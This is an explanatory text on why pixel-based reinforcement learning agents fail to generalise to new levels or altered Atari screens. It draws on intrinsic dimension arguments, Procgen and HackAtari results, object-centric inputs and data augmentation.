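When images have a low intrinsic dimension, a moderate number of training frames can include a close match for most new frames of the same kind. A recoloured screen or a new level may still be far from all of them. In one platform game, agents solved 99 per cent of their 100 training levels but only 67 per cent of new ones. Recolouring one character reduced several Atari agents' scores to zero. Agents cope better when their training data include such changes, or when their input leaves out the details that change.

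### Inside and outside the training set

Suppose that the true value function $f$ and the network's estimate $g$ both change by at most $L$ per unit of pixel distance, and that $g$ is correct on the training frames. If $x_i$ is the training frame nearest to a new frame $x$, then

$$|g(x) - f(x)| \le 2L\,\lVert x - x_i\rVert,$$

because each function can change by at most $L$ times the distance between the two frames. On a low-dimensional set, enough training frames make this distance small everywhere, so the network can interpolate, or fill in the values between known examples. But more frames from the same set cannot bring an outside image any closer than the set itself.

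Brightening the background of a full-screen Pong frame by $\delta$, while leaving the ball and paddles unchanged, does not affect the state variables or the best move. But it changes nearly all of the 33,600 pixels, so the new frame lies about $\delta\sqrt{33{,}600}$, or $183\delta$, from the old one. Moving the ball gives a distance of at most 4. On a scale of 256 grey levels, brightening the background by one level gives a distance of 0.72, and by six levels 4.3, more than any movement of the ball. The console has only eight shades of grey. If these were evenly spaced, brightening the background by one shade would give a distance of 26.

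A large distance does not always cause mistakes. Brightening the background adds roughly the same amount to the squared distance from every stored frame, so a nearest-neighbour learner would still pick the frame with the ball and paddles in the right places. A network can still fail, because each filter in its first layer computes a weighted sum of pixels, and the brighter background adds $\delta$ times the sum of the weights. If the background never changes during training, nothing drives that sum towards zero. A filter covering eight by eight pixels in four frames has 256 weights. If they average 0.01, one console shade adds 0.37 to the filter's output across the whole background, and training never adjusted the later layers to such signals.

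### How many levels an agent needs

Researchers often test generalisation with games that generate each level from a random seed. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. They trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a plain three-layer convolutional network and by a deeper one.

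| Training levels | Plain, training | Plain, new | Deeper, training | Deeper, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so the better scores further down the table come from more varied experience rather than longer training. Both networks were trained on the same kind of images, so intrinsic dimension cannot explain why the deeper one generalised better with 500 or more training levels.

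In a second game by Cobbe and colleagues, the agent moves through a maze one cell at a time and sees only the nine-by-nine block of cells around it. Nothing in these images varies gradually, so at the smallest distances their dimension is zero, like that of the brick patterns in Breakout. Yet the deeper network needed 32,000 training mazes to solve 93 per cent of new ones, a success rate it reached in CoinRun with between 2,000 and 4,000 training levels. The number of possible layouts probably matters more here than the number of continuous variables. The comparison is not exact, because the maze agents also had to remember where they had been.

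*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 16 games, known together as Procgen. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they scored as well on new levels as on the training levels. In another experiment, the agents played the same levels in the same order every time, roughly as in an Atari game. They became competent at the first several levels in most games, but when the levels came in random order, their play showed that they had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

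Some of these games are still hard to learn from few levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared random play with agents trained on 200 levels. On new levels of Fruitbot, the agents scored 22.9 and random play scored −2.7. On new levels of Heist, a maze with locked doors, the agents scored 2.9 and random play scored 3.2, so nothing measurable that the agents had learned carried over. Training for 25 million steps instead of 8 million raised the Heist score on the training levels to 6.9, about twice the random-play score, but did not improve the score on new levels. Both training lengths are short compared with the 200 million steps used in the original Procgen experiments.

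Keshari also found that scores can depend on how an agent turns its network's output into moves. In Miner, agents that drew moves from their learned probabilities scored 5.9 on new levels, about five times the 1.2 scored by random play. With the same networks, agents that always took the most probable move scored only 0.6, possibly because an agent without randomness can repeat a failing sequence of moves forever.

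The choice of demonstrations also affects generalisation. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) trained networks to imitate experts on 200 levels of Heist and of a maze game. The networks did equally well on these levels whether they copied ordinary experts or experts with restricted information. On new levels, those that copied the restricted experts kept improving as training went on, while the others' scores fell slightly. An expert who cannot see the whole maze has to search it, and searching probably works in more mazes than a memorised route does.

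Lumine 2, which trained on many different games, went much further and completed an expansion absent from its training data.

### Familiar games with one thing changed

*HackAtari* (2024) presents software that alters a running Atari game's memory, for example to recolour an object or hold an opponent still. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues used it to test agents trained on 200 million frames of the original games. Some of the scores for two of the six algorithms follow.

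| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, altered | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| Breakout, all bricks coloured red | 391 | 413 | 303 | 247 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after each return | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
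| Space Invaders, shields moved one pixel | 1,406 | 1,533 | 11,514 | 10,415 |

Pixel distance is a poor predictor of these losses. The bricks in Breakout cover about 5,000 pixels at the start, while the paddle and ball cover fewer than a hundred. Yet recolouring the bricks did not reduce PPO's score, because the agent can play without using their colour. Recolouring the paddle and ball reduced the score by 99 per cent, because the agent has to locate the ball to play.

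People handled such changes much better than the agents did. In an online study with 128 participants, each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the original and an altered version. Average scores rose on 13 games and fell on two. The agents had trained for the equivalent of more than a month of play, though people bring prior knowledge from outside the game.

The result for Pong shows how a low dimension can hide a mistake. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the ball's height $b$ and the opponent's height $e$ are nearly equal in the training frames. Consider an agent that moves its paddle to the height

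$$a\,b + (1-a)\,e.$$

During training, every value of $a$ gives nearly the same result, because the opponent's height adds almost no dimension of its own to the frames. Training therefore barely favours one value over another. If the opponent then stops 40 pixels above the ball, an agent with $a = 1$ still moves to the right height, but one with $a = 1/2$ misses by 20 pixels. Blüml and colleagues report that trained agents do rely on the opponent's position.

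An agent's score can also fall for reasons unrelated to how well it reads the screen. In Kangaroo, the player can earn points by punching enemies or by climbing to a baby kangaroo. In a version with all the dangers removed, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. The agents had learned to favour fighting over the rescue, and there were no longer any enemies to fight.

### Object lists instead of pixels

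An agent that receives a list of object positions cannot be confused by colour. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) presents software that extracts such lists from the console's memory. Pong has three moving objects, so their coordinates in the last two frames make 12 numbers, compared with 28,224 for a frame stack. On eight unaltered games, agents trained on these lists did at least as well as agents trained on pixels.

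Agents given a small input can still learn the shortcut in Pong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained agents on several kinds of input, and all of them reached the perfect score of 21. When the opponent stood still, the pixel agent fell to −4.4 and the agent with an object list fell to −21, the worst possible result. An agent that saw the objects as pictures on a blank background still scored 20. The researchers suggest that convolutional filters favour relations between nearby things, such as the ball and the agent's paddle when the ball bounces. They also point to earlier evidence that agents trained directly on the altered versions play them as well as the original, so the changes do not make the game harder to learn.

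The choice of coordinates can make a larger difference than the choice between pixels and lists. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents each object's position relative to the player. If the whole picture shifts by $s$, an object at $p$ and a player at $q$ both move by $s$, and

$$(p+s) - (q+s) = p - q,$$

so the input stays the same. They compared the following agents on Pong without retraining them for the changes. Both list agents used the same type of network.

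| Input | Original | Picture shifted | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 17 | −19 | 17 |
| Object list, screen coordinates | 18 | −9 | −19 |
| Object list, relative coordinates | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The pixel agent failed on a shifted picture even though its filters detect a ball anywhere on the screen. The layers after the filters have separate weights for each position, so a ball in a new position can produce a different response.

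Relative coordinates help only if the reference point matters for the task. In a chasing game called Tag, agents made 22.4 catches per episode when positions were measured from the player, but 1.4 when they were measured from a fixed landmark. All these agents received perfect object positions. A detector that found the objects from pixels would itself have to generalise to new colours and backgrounds.

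### Why augmentation can help although it adds dimensions

Augmentation can teach a network to ignore a change without an object list, because each altered copy of a frame keeps the original's correct output. If the change has $m$ components, the dimension of the training images rises from $d$ to as much as $d+m$. A learner that works cell by cell at a resolution of $h$ then has $h^{-(d+m)}$ cells to fill. But each real frame provides copies for about $h^{-m}$ of them without any extra play, so the number of real frames needed is

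$$\frac{h^{-(d+m)}}{h^{-m}} = h^{-d},$$

the same as before. For the four variables of a Pong frame, a resolution of 0.1 gives 10,000 cells. Varying the background brightness raises this to 100,000, but 10,000 real frames are still enough. In return, frames with a brighter background now lie inside the training set, where the network can interpolate.

Varying the screen during training works only for changes that someone has thought of in advance, and only if those changes are irrelevant to the game. Varying the brightness in Pong does not prepare an agent for an opponent that stands still. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost's colour shows whether it is dangerous, so an agent trained to ignore colour would lose information it needs.

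An augmentation can help even if it doesn't resemble anything in the game. In their CoinRun study, Cobbe and colleagues covered parts of each training frame with rectangles of random colours, and agents trained on 500 levels then scored higher on new ones. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more. Combining the rectangles with two other standard methods was only slightly better than using the best of the three alone, so these methods may all correct much the same weakness.

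### When features have too few dimensions

Augmentation specifies which directions a network should ignore. Ordinary training also removes directions, and it can remove too many. In *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied networks that predict lists of numbers, such as an expert's motor commands. They used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimensions of the features in the last hidden layer ($d_H$) and of the correct outputs ($d_Y$). They varied $d_H$ mainly through weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

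When the feature dimension $d_H$ was below $d_Y$, errors on both training and test data were larger at lower values of $d_H$. One reason is that a smooth final layer cannot raise the dimension of its input, so it cannot produce some of the correct outputs.

When $d_H$ was above $d_Y$, its relationship to test error depended on the data. Reducing $d_H$ towards $d_Y$ lowered the error when examples were few or outputs were noisy, probably because the model had used the extra dimensions to fit chance patterns in the training set. When data were plentiful and clean, a higher $d_H$ was associated with lower error. In classification, however, earlier work cited in the paper found that accuracy was higher when the last hidden layer had a lower dimension.

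In one task, networks controlled the running Cheetah from images. The stacks of three colour frames had an estimated dimension of 8.96, and the six motor commands had an estimated dimension, $d_Y$, of 6.00. Andriopoulos and colleagues trained the networks on 20,000 or 80,000 expert examples and then let them control the robot. The networks did best when $d_H$ was close to 6. Networks with similar prediction errors sometimes differed greatly in how well they controlled the robot, so the researchers propose the gap between $d_H$ and $d_Y$ as an additional guide for choosing a network before testing it on a real robot.

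The test data came from the same source as the training data, so these results concern interpolation and do not show how the networks would handle a recoloured robot. Weight decay also affects more than dimension, because a strong penalty can stop a network from fitting its training data. Varying dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, gave a similar pattern, but this does not prove that dimension itself causes the errors.

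Nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension can be biased when applied to network features, and Andriopoulos and colleagues consider theirs reliable only below about 20. In two of their harder tasks, the outputs seem to have more dimensions than the inputs. For a robot hand that moves a ball, the estimates are 6.9 for the inputs and 19.8 for the outputs, and for a humanoid that walks using image input, they are 9.4 and 14.8.

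A smooth rule that computes actions from inputs also cannot raise the dimension, so either these estimates are wrong or the recorded actions depend on something the inputs do not show, such as random variation in the expert's behaviour. In both tasks, $d_H$ was below $d_Y$ even without weight decay, and the test errors were large. The paper attributes these errors to features with too few dimensions, but if the actions are partly random, some of the error would remain however many dimensions the features had.
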